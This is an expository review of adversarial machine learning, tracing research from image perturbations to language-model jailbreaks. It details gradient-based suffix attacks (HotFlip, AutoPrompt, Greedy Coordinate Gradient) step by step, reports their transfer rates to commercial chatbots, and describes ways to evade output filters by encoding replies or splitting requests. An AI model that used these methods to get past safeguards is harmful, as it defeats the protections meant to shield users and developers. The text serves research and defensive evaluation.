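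Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, pointed out that robust accuracy is also not quite a worst-case measure, because it takes the worst change to each picture but averages over pictures chosen at random. An attacker who can choose the picture can submit ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong (the test set attack), then keep resubmitting that image. If a CIFAR-10 classifier errs on 2% of ordinary images, an attacker with 10,000 submissions needs about 50 to find an error and can repeat it with the other 9,950. The classifier's error rate on ordinary images would have to fall to about one in 10,000 to hold this attacker to a 5% success rate.

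In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that to an attacker, 70% robust accuracy means that at least one of four tries will probably work. If the tries are independent, the chance is 76%.

The average error rate under attack is more useful when attackers can't rehearse. Goodfellow gives the example of a checkpoint where guards may arrest anyone the face-recognition system rejects. There, the error rate approximates the share of people who could get in with the right patterned glasses, and a low rate would discourage attempts. If intruders can buy the same system and practise at home, they can look for someone whose face works, and a low rate offers much less protection.

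### Carlini's warning

Carlini (2024) applied the worst-case argument to language models in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended. He said that a picture of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" threatens nobody, and that attackers interested him because they provide an estimate of the true worst case. If someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance, because the attacker could have used any input that might arise by chance.

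This argument is valid, but it requires an attacker who searches all the relevant inputs well. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often that failure would happen without an attacker. Random noise, for instance, rarely produces the patterns that fool image classifiers, so someone worried only about accidents could reasonably accept a model that fails the test.

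Carlini said that researchers in his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. Robust accuracy had plateaued, and he had broken a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character of code. He advised the audience to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, because solving it would require solving adversarial examples too. Ensuring that a model never gives bomb-making instructions, whatever anyone types, seems to be such a problem.

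The talk still supports the case for a measurable problem, because Carlini knew from measurement that the defences had failed. For images, the objective is to give the original label, but he did not know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 when a reply explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. When asked, he said text might be easier to defend than images because it has far fewer dimensions. But he said he could judge an image defence in two days, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

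### A toy problem for text

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, proposed toy problems for language models. They argued that the usual tests don't separate whether a developer trained a model to refuse something from whether an attacker can undo that training. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. A model that was never trained to withhold such text may reproduce it for anyone who asks, so its score doesn't measure its resistance to attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, independently described similar difficulties.

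A typical test of an attack on a language model has several parts that can go wrong. Researchers collect harmful requests, search for prompts that make a compliant reply more likely, and use another model to judge whether the result is harmful. If that judge is a commercial model, its owner may update it, and the same attack may then get a different score. Schwinn and colleagues also noted that automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence, which makes it hard to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. On images, white-box attacks could generally defeat any undefended network, so a network that resisted them had probably gained something from its defence.

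They suggested narrower goals, such as getting a model to use slurs, which software can detect far more easily than harm in general. Another option is to drop harm altogether and measure how well an attack produces a fixed piece of text. One version could work as follows. Take a model with public weights, a fixed prompt q and a fixed target reply t. The attacker may add exactly k tokens, s, to the end of the prompt, and tries to

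maximise log P(t | q followed by s) over all s of length k

There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The attack succeeds if the model's most likely reply is exactly the target string t. Scoring requires no judge, and two laboratories with the same model and settings should get nearly the same score.

The logarithm makes partial progress visible. Suppose the target has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The whole target has a probability of 0.00065 and a loss of 7.3. If a new suffix raises the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the loss falls to 2.7. The model might still begin its reply with a different word, so a test that recorded only success or failure could show no change.

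Schwinn and colleagues also proposed training a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would know in advance that at least one successful input exists, so they could blame any failure on the attack. But that input may be impossible for any search to find. If the trigger is five random tokens from the same vocabulary, there are 10²⁵ candidates, and the gradient need not point towards the right one. A good attack might fail this test and still find jailbreaks, because jailbreaks can take many forms.

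The fixed target has a similar weakness. Researchers often use an opening such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" as a stand-in for compliance. Carlini said this sometimes works but can't rule out other ways of getting the answer. A model could also produce the opening and generate nothing useful after it. The length limit k is as artificial as ε, because someone jailbreaking a chatbot can write as much as the system accepts.

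### When solutions fit only the score

By 2018, Goodfellow was calling the outcome of the toy game disappointing. The best defences came from directly optimising the score, and they did not generalise beyond the limit. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network held up well against attacks limited by the L∞ norm but failed against attacks limited by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Defences with a mathematical proof had the same problem, because each proof covered only one norm.

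Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers needed more realistic tests. They also questioned whether the toy problem was easy to measure. Finding the worst change within ε is computationally intractable in general, so researchers rely on approximate searches, and three papers had already shown that a total of 18 defences were weaker than reported. The fixed rules do make it easy to refute a claim that the classifier is safe on a particular picture, because a single misclassified version within the limit disproves it.

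Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged that their own proposal could repeat this history. People had found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, got past most leading models, and automated attacks had not revealed this. Real products also have filters and monitoring that a test of a single model leaves out. Schwinn and colleagues therefore presented simple problems as a complement to realistic ones, which seems the most defensible version of the view.

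Resistance to small perturbations is necessary for real robustness but not sufficient, so a decade of work on it is harder to justify. Such a condition is useful if it separates good systems from bad ones, or if meeting it brings real robustness closer. A handful of papers was enough to show that ordinary networks failed it in 2013. That failure gave engineers little reason to change a product whose attackers had easier options. The thousands of papers that followed were justified only if meeting the condition brought real robustness closer, and the defences' failure to generalise undermined that case.

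Robustness to small perturbations may not be necessary for a secure product. A website that bans users after one prohibited upload could be reasonably safe with a classifier that fails against perturbations of 8/255. The attacker in the toy problem has less freedom than a real one but usually knows far more, so the problem is not simply an easier version of the real one. Carlini acknowledged in his talk that the toy problem might have been too hard. In earlier slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more work on practical systems, where he thought success was still possible. Ten years of failure on the toy problem is therefore weaker evidence against practical defences than the figure of 9,000 papers suggests.

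According to the same slides, the field learned how to evaluate defences properly, which would have been much harder without fixed rules. The mistake was arguably letting defenders train on the same kind of attack used to score them. Gilmer and colleagues suggested keeping whole families of image changes out of training and using them only for the final test. A text benchmark could likewise let defenders train against fixed-length suffixes, then test their defences on rephrased requests. Scoring would be messier, but the benchmark would directly test Goodfellow's original hope that a solution to the toy problem would work elsewhere.

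## The case that attacks on language models are a different problem

A third view is that attacks on language models have more in common with ordinary computer security than with image perturbations, regardless of how valuable the image research was. Toy problems might make language models easier to study, but they would not make jailbreaks more like perturbed photographs.

Attacks on image classifiers were unusual by the standards of computer security because they could be largely automated. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that people find most new attacks on software and cryptographic protocols through ingenuity, with automated tools as assistants. Full automation works only when an attack reduces to a fairly simple search, as in password cracking. Against image classifiers, projected gradient descent broke defences far more effectively than any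 person could, so the human attacker's job was to write the code and run it. Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that this had surprised him as a security researcher. Nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled C++ program to find its bugs, so people have to look for them one by one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a defence for a language model is closer to this older kind of work.

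The fullest statement of this view is a position paper by Rando and colleagues, including Carlini. They released it in February 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and it appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they use jailbreaks as their first example of all three.

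### Harder to define

A computer can check whether an attack on an image has succeeded, but there is no equivalent check for a jailbreak because harm has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that even human non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Early studies searched replies for certain phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to decide, which leaves harm as vaguely defined as before.

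The attacker's freedom is also hard to limit. Attackers can use any prompt, and researchers also have to consider those who download a model and then train it further or delete some of its weights. Studying attackers who can retrain an image classifier would be pointless, since they could simply ruin its accuracy. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model may still get it by retraining the model, even if that ruins the model's other abilities.

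Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, proposed a different kind of limit. Since every attempt takes computing time, they suggested capping the number of times an attacker may run the model, and set their own cap at 513,000 runs spread over two models. Laboratories that share a cap can compare results, much as they could with ε. But the cap measures only the effort of a computer search. A person who copies a working role play from a forum needs a single run, however long its author spent on it. Nasr and colleagues reject such limits for another reason. They don't regard a defence as secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours.

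### Harder to solve

For an image classifier, the loss that the attacker raises is closely linked to the attacker's goal of getting a wrong label. With ten labels, a loss above 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) means the correct label has a probability below 10%, so some other label is more probable and the attack has succeeded. A loss below 0.69 means the correct label has a probability above 50%, so the attack has failed.

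Jailbreaks have no such thresholds. Attackers usually optimise for a compliant opening, which is only a proxy for a harmful answer and is itself hard to optimise for over discrete tokens. Rando and colleagues describe the available methods as extremely inefficient and close to random search. They add that the strongest attacks now often come from human experts, who use tricks such as role play and long conversations that are hard to express as a loss. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini treated prompts that people type as a separate category and compared them to social engineering, the security term for manipulating people. He described almost every other attack as a choice of loss function and optimiser.

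A mathematical proof of robustness needs a stated set of inputs, such as every picture within 8/255 of the original, and adversarial training on images also starts from such a set. Developers of language models have no equivalent set, so they train against attacks they have already seen, add filters or randomly alter the prompt. According to Rando and colleagues, none of these methods produces a system whose security anyone can properly quantify.

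The part of this claim about attacks depends on how good the search methods are, and they are improving. In a June 2026 preprint listed by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues reported an automated black-box attack that considerably outperformed earlier ones, even against a hardened model with a separate detector.

### Harder to evaluate

The judge models that score replies make mistakes. Researchers also have to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, since a language model that refuses every request is safe but useless. For a classifier, they can measure the drop in accuracy on ordinary test images, but no single test covers everything that people use language models for.

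Researchers have also lost a useful check on their tests of defences. An attacker with no limit on how much they can change an image can always fool a classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if a defence survived such an attacker, the test was flawed. Schwinn and colleagues observe that this check doesn't carry over to language models, where even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of manual effort.

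Defences for language models are also more expensive for outsiders to test. Independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences in the earlier work on images, but Schwinn and colleagues doubted that this would happen again, because language models cost much more to run and the attacks are so slow. They were too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences later the same year. However, that team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which supports the point that this testing takes substantial resources.

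Commercial models add a further difficulty because companies change them without notice. In 2023, Zou and colleagues computed attack strings on public models and found that the strings also worked on commercial ones. Some of these later resisted the strings, but Schwinn and colleagues could not tell whether the developers had fixed the underlying weakness or only made it harder to see.

### Whether harder problems are a bad sign

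Rando and colleagues list four objections to their position. The first is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to real threats. Researchers could have set an artificial limit on text attacks, such as allowing only jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix, but they mostly chose not to. The critics of 2018 had asked for something close to this.

Rando and colleagues respond that a paper should state which of two purposes it serves. A paper that exposes a real danger can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely. One that aims at scientific understanding should study a narrow, formal problem, because researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving broader ones. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the formal image problem gave the attacker the model's weights, which someone attacking a commercial chatbot seldom has.

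In a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando complained that many jailbreak papers serve neither purpose. They raise the success rate of a known trick, such as role play, by a few percentage points. Rando wanted papers to reveal new kinds of weakness, and cited the history of research on buffer overflows, a classic type of software bug, as a good example.

### Whether it is easier to forbid an output

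The second objection is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than protecting an image classifier from attack. The classifier has to get every case right, answering "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. A language model only has to avoid giving instructions for explosives, whatever the prompt, and a filter that checks every reply seems well suited to enforcing such a rule.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons why no such filter can be fully reliable. One is that a user can ask for the reply in code, for example with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet. Let y be a forbidden reply and g a reversible code. If the user can undo g, then g(y) is just as dangerous as y, and the filter ought to forbid it as well. But for any harmless text h, some code turns y into h. If the filter has no information about which codes the user knows,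 it would therefore have to forbid h too. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the only consistent rules are to forbid everything or to forbid nothing.

This proof is about the worst case. To make bomb instructions come out as a particular muffin recipe, the user would need a code that links those two texts, which is hard to devise without already having the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would use codes that work on any text. The simplest of these produce obvious gibberish, and a developer could block any reply that the filter can't read, though this would also deny such replies to people with legitimate reasons for wanting them.

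Glukhov and colleagues also argued that a user could obtain harmful output in harmless pieces, without encoding anything. Ransomware, for example, is software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be harmless, so a user could request each one in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards. A filter that checks one reply at a time would have no reason to block any of them. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, although the model may be able to explain that too. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat this as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

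Rando and colleagues make the same point about splitting up requests, and say it is still hard even to define what "never" producing harmful content would mean. They also consider methods for detecting signs of unwanted behaviour in a model's internal activity. Similar methods could detect attacked images until newer attacks evaded them, and other researchers have already found ways to evade the language model versions.

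### Whether partial protection is enough

The third objection is that a developer can surround a model with enough other safeguards to make failures rare. Text gives defenders an advantage over images. Schwinn and colleagues point out that early image detectors had to find changes too faint to see, and could not spot an attack from the output because an image classifier returns only a label. Prompts and replies have meanings that a safeguard classifier can assess, and such classifiers have performed well in tests. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters did not remove the underlying weakness, but still considered them useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

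Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems protect users, but they object that the systems' complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them thoroughly. They cite past cases in which this led to serious security breaches. Ordinary security depends heavily on partial measures, so their objection seems a stronger argument for giving researchers access than for doing without the layers.

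The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case. Suppose a new model cuts the success rate of a typical attempt from 10% to 0.1%. Someone who tries a few prompts will almost certainly fail, but someone who can make 5,000 independent attempts still has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether anyone gets 5,000 attempts depends on how quickly the company notices and closes the account, which has little to do with the model.

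### Fewer degrees of freedom

In a reply to the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave, Carlini suggested that text might be easier to defend than images because the input is smaller. His rough comparison was that an image classifier can have a million continuous inputs, whereas a prompt might have a thousand words, each drawn from about 100,000 possible tokens.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested whether a language model's vulnerability depends on how much of its input the attacker controls. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called activations. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives an attacker about 16 bits of control. In a small model with 70 million parameters, the activations for that token are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Fort tried to force this model to produce exact sequences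 of random tokens. He had to replace about 8 input tokens to control one output token, but when he altered the activations directly, he needed only about 1/24 of one token's activations. Measured in bits of control, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other, which suggests that attacks through text are weaker mainly because the attacker controls fewer bits.

Jain and colleagues saw the same weakness in practice. They tested a filter that rejects text a language model finds improbable, and it caught nearly all of the gibberish strings produced by Zou and colleagues' method. When they changed the attack to favour more natural text, it struggled to get past the filter and the model's refusals at once. They would have expected an optimiser to do both easily with images. They also estimated that the text attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks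 on images. The filter also rejected between 6% and 9% of ordinary requests on average.

These results explain why automated searches for text attacks had trouble in 2023, but they don't show that few successful attacks exist. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Text is hard to search because it lacks the smooth changes that let a gradient guide the search. People who write jailbreaks don't need a gradient, because they can use the meaning of a prompt to work out what to try next. Fort's test was also much stricter than a jailbreak, which can succeed with any of a huge number of harmful replies.

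Even if text turns out to be easier to defend, Carlini still doubts that he could tell from testing whether someone had solved the problem.

### Where the three views part

When Zou and colleagues published their attack on language models in 2023, they said these models might follow the same pattern as vision systems. Attacks on vision systems were still widespread, and developers almost never used the best defences, which were slow, reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs and usually worked against only a narrow class of attacks. If that pattern holds, the image research was a fair guide to what language models would face, even though it produced few usable defences.

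The three views lead to different expectations about what should carry over from images to text. People who valued the small-perturbation problem as a first step would expect gradient-based search to keep finding attacks and training against attacks to keep giving some protection. Those who see jailbreaks as a security problem would expect both to do poorly without a limit on the input. They would keep the rule that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works, which security researchers had followed long before. The critics of 2018 would expect defences built around ε to fail, but their argument doesn't settle whether the search methods are useful elsewhere. People also disagree about whether the explanations for faint patterns in images apply to jailbreaks, and whether public leaderboards can measure progress when nobody can define harm exactly. The largest disagreement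 is over jailbreaks that people write by hand. If these are a separate kind of attack, closer to social engineering, methods that carried over perfectly for computed attacks could still miss the ones that most users try.

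## Searching for attacks with gradients, from pixels to text

Gradient-based search was the main tool of research on image perturbations. If that research was good preparation for jailbreaks, this tool should be the clearest example of what carried over. It did carry over, but projected gradient descent relies on small steps that an attack on text can't take, and researchers needed about six years to find a good enough substitute.

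### Why a gradient step fails on text

A language model's first layer looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding. The later layers are smooth calculations, so software can compute how the loss changes with the embedding, just as it does with pixels. An attacker can change a pixel from 0.60 to 0.56 and still have a valid pixel, but a slightly changed embedding is no longer in the table, so it doesn't match any token the attacker could type into a chatbot.

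Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to build an attack when they could use the gradient-optimized embeddings directly. The hard part is turning those embeddings back into text.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, each with a two-number embedding (u, v), and an attacker wants to lower the loss (u − 1)² + v². The prompt currently contains A, at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). A small step against the gradient leads to (0.2, 0), where the loss is 0.64. But the nearest token to that point is still A, so rounding to a real token undoes the step.

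The attacker can instead use the gradient to predict what a whole swap would do, by multiplying it by the difference between the two embeddings:

predicted change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

| Swap A for | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | −2 | −0.75 |
| D | (−1, 1) | +2 | +4 |

The prediction correctly rules out D, but it ranks B first, and B makes the loss worse. B is too far away for the gradient's prediction to be reliable. If the attacker runs the model on the two candidates with the best predictions and compares their true losses, the attacker will find that C is better. Gradient attacks on text came to rely on this combination of a quick prediction and an exact check.

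### HotFlip, universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the prediction to attack a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, in which the entry for the actual character is 1 and the rest are 0. Swapping character a for character b changes two entries, so

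predicted change in loss = gradient entry for b − gradient entry for a

One forward run and one backward run through the model give this number for every possible swap. Testing each swap separately would take 13,800 runs for a 200-character story with a 70-character alphabet.

The attack could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. In a story about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, changing one letter switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology.

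Besides the gradient, Ebrahimi and colleagues took two other ideas from image research. They capped the number of changed characters, which is an L0 limit, and they tried adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacks. Under the cap, character changes barely affected human readers, who sorted 87.5% of the original stories correctly and 85.7% of the altered ones. Changing whole words was harder because a single swap can change the correct answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. The group therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these rules they found attacks for just 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

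Wallace, Feng and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) by leaving the original text unchanged. Image researchers had found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier when added to many different pictures. Wallace and colleagues looked for a textual equivalent, a short string that causes a chosen error when added before any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, listed the most promising tokens for each position, and ran the model on the leading candidates. They also tried projected gradient descent, but it was slower.

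Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search had to exclude words that express an opinion, since putting "amazing" before a negative review would be a trivial way to fool the classifier. For another model, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence did follow. These added words, called triggers, also transferred to other models. One that made the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text also worked on a version three times the size.

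The GPT-2 attack already looked a lot like a jailbreak. It had no size limit and no correct label to preserve. The researchers couldn't expect to get one exact sentence after every input, so they aimed for a kind of content, which they represented with thirty racist sentences. But GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same search to study what a language model has learned. A badly worded prompt can lead researchers to underestimate this. The method used the gradient to pick a shortlist of tokens for one position in the prompt, then ran the model with each one and kept the best. The language model RoBERTa classified 85.2% of film reviews correctly with a prompt written by a person and 91.4% with a prompt from the search, although the second prompt made no sense to a reader. The idea behind the search came from image attacks,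 and the next generation of attacks borrowed it from *AutoPrompt*.

### Attacks that missed known solutions

These methods did poorly when researchers first tried them on chatbots. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested whether two recent attacks could make three models produce short toxic phrases by adding up to 30 tokens to a conversation. ARCA swaps tokens with help from the gradient, and GBDA searches over smooth mixtures of tokens. At best, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 but only 8% on Vicuna, an open chatbot whose training discouraged such replies. GBDA reached 1% on Vicuna.

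One reason the attacks did poorly against Vicuna is that a marker separates the user's text from the reply, so the attacker doesn't control the tokens immediately before the output. Earlier attacks had often controlled those tokens, which is easier. This difference didn't settle whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak.

To find out, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for instance, but it may close a bracket instead if the earlier text opened one around a first name. For each test, the researchers ran GPT-2 on up to a million openings, picked a rare continuation that one of them produced, and checked whether the attacks could find any opening that produced it. Brute force solved every test, because the researchers had used it to find the solutions. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten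 times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%.

The searches had missed inputs that existed. This doesn't show that Vicuna had such inputs, since the tests used only GPT-2 and harmless targets. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed on chatbots, partly because gradient attacks through images had worked every time on models that accept both images and text.

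### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, confirmed the conjecture the following month. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, leaves the user's harmful request intact and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing.

If the request is for bomb-making instructions, the target might be "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to that opening.

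Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model start its reply with "Sure" and a restatement of the request, and relied on the model to continue from there. They did not target a complete set of instructions because many different replies would serve the attacker, and the search would have to commit to one. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too loose, because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke might also produce it. Repeating the request ties the agreement to the right subject.

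With the settings in the paper, the search works as follows:

1. Put 20 placeholder tokens after the request.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of the 20 positions. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted drop in loss.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from the resulting 5,120 and run the model on each to get its true loss.
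4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, then return to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary for general readers by Zou, Wang and colleagues, puts the vocabulary of a model like Llama at about 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens has about 640,000 possible single swaps. The search uses the gradient to narrow these to fewer than 1%, then checks a tenth of what remains. The gradient is used only to choose which swaps to check, whereas in projected gradient descent it determines the attacker's next step.

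Greedy Coordinate Gradient differs from AutoPrompt mainly in step 3. AutoPrompt picks one position and makes all its checks there, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient spreads the same number of checks over every position. Zou and colleagues compared the two by trying to make Vicuna output 100 harmful strings word for word. Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 88% and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta, Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%. GBDA and PEZ, another method that searches over continuous values and converts the result to tokens, never produced an exact match on either model.

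The gap is much smaller on the task that resembles a jailbreak, where any reply that attempts the harmful request counts as a success. On Vicuna, Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 99% of requests and AutoPrompt on 95%. AutoPrompt, which dates from 2020, could therefore have jailbroken Vicuna almost every time with the right loss. The better search mattered more on Llama 2, where a single suffix designed to work on many requests succeeded on 84% of new requests when found with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

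Zou and colleagues suggested that nobody had done this earlier because research on text attacks had concentrated on fooling classifiers. Those attacks had to stay close to the original text to preserve its correct label, so a string of junk would have proved little. On this account, text researchers adopted a size limit from image work, and that limit delayed their use of a search method that also came from image work. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because Carlini and colleagues had put no such limit on the attacks that failed in June.

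### Transfer to commercial chatbots

The search needs a model's weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for suffixes that worked on several open models at once, adding up the losses and gradients over 25 requests and as many as four models. Then they pasted the suffixes into commercial chatbots. These are the success rates on 388 new requests, all for models from 2023:

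| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, made on four open models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, but GPT-4's rate in these figures is far lower. The 2.1% for Claude applies only to Claude 2. For Google's PaLM 2, the researchers generated eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

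Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT, which may explain why the attack worked best on GPT-3.5. Running the search for too long made the suffix too specific to the open models, so it transferred less well. One member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

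Later tests found weaker transfer. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) found that suffixes made on Vicuna worked on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, 4% to GPT-4 and none to Claude. The comparison with earlier tests isn't exact, because this one used a stricter judge and newer versions of the OpenAI models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found inconsistent transfer across 13 open models. Models trained on people's preferences between replies were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran directly on them. Those trained only on examples of good replies refused many unsafe requests, but adding a suffix easily jailbroke them.

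The 2023 rates are best read as results for the models of that time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) says the latest models have better defences against these suffixes, though it gives no measurements. The original result still showed that someone without access to a commercial model's weights could attack it by computation, much as earlier researchers had used substitute models to attack image classifiers.

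### What the search costs

Finding one 20-token suffix takes 500 rounds of 512 checks, or 256,000 runs of the model, plus one run per round to compute the gradient. The image attack that Mądry and colleagues used to test their CIFAR-10 network took 20 gradient steps to set 3,072 values. If a gradient step takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, because the software also has to work backwards through the network, the image attack needs the equivalent of 60 runs. The text attack needs more than 4,000 times as many, and each run uses a much larger model.

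Model size alone does not explain the difference. Carlini and colleagues attacked the same general kind of chatbot through images and limited the search to 500 gradient steps. Pixels can be changed in small steps, so the search did not need the 512 checks in every round.

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported more than 80 seconds per round on two A100s, high-end graphics processors at the time, and about 12 hours for a full search. An attacker can reuse the result of one search if the suffix works on many requests. The search time is a bigger problem for someone testing a defence, who may need a new search for every version of the defence and every request.

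The search takes so much computation partly because of the loss it minimizes. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss on each token of the target and found that the first was the hardest to obtain. Once a model has produced "Sure", the rest follows fairly easily. The standard loss weights every token equally, so progress on the easy ones can obscure progress on the first. Liu and colleagues optimized for the first token alone before adding the others. With the same total number of rounds, the success rate on new requests to Llama 2 rose from 19.5% to 39.0%.

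That starting point of 19.5% is far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same chatbot. The two groups used different requests and different ways of deciding whether a reply was harmful, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each difference contributed to the gap.

### Agreement without harm

The target opening is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. The chance of a harmful answer is

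P(harm) = P(opening) × P(harm | opening) + P(no opening) × P(harm | no opening)

The search is designed to raise only P(opening). If P(opening) reaches 95%, but the model follows that opening with a harmful answer only 40% of the time and never gives a harmful answer without the opening, the attack works 38% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues saw a version of this in their experiments. In one case Vicuna produced the abusive phrase the attack was designed to elicit, then said it was joking and that its developers had programmed it to be polite. The automatic check counted this as a success because the output contained the phrase.

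Scoring attacks by looking for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", has a similar problem. Chao and colleagues compared Zou and colleagues' phrase-based check with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 replies. The check counted 23% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 16% of the actual jailbreaks.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The attack succeeded on 93.3% of requests when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and on 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the content. For a small Llama model, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. They also added randomness to the search to help it escape dead ends. This raised the first score for the Llama model to 73.6% but left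 the GPT-4o score about the same, so the search had got better at avoiding refusals without producing more harmful answers.

On GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, GPT-4o judged only 4% of the attacks successful. Tan and colleagues suggested that larger models are harder to search, but their three models came from three companies and also differed in safety training. They used only 200 rounds of 100 checks, less than a tenth of the original number, so the result is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do to that model.

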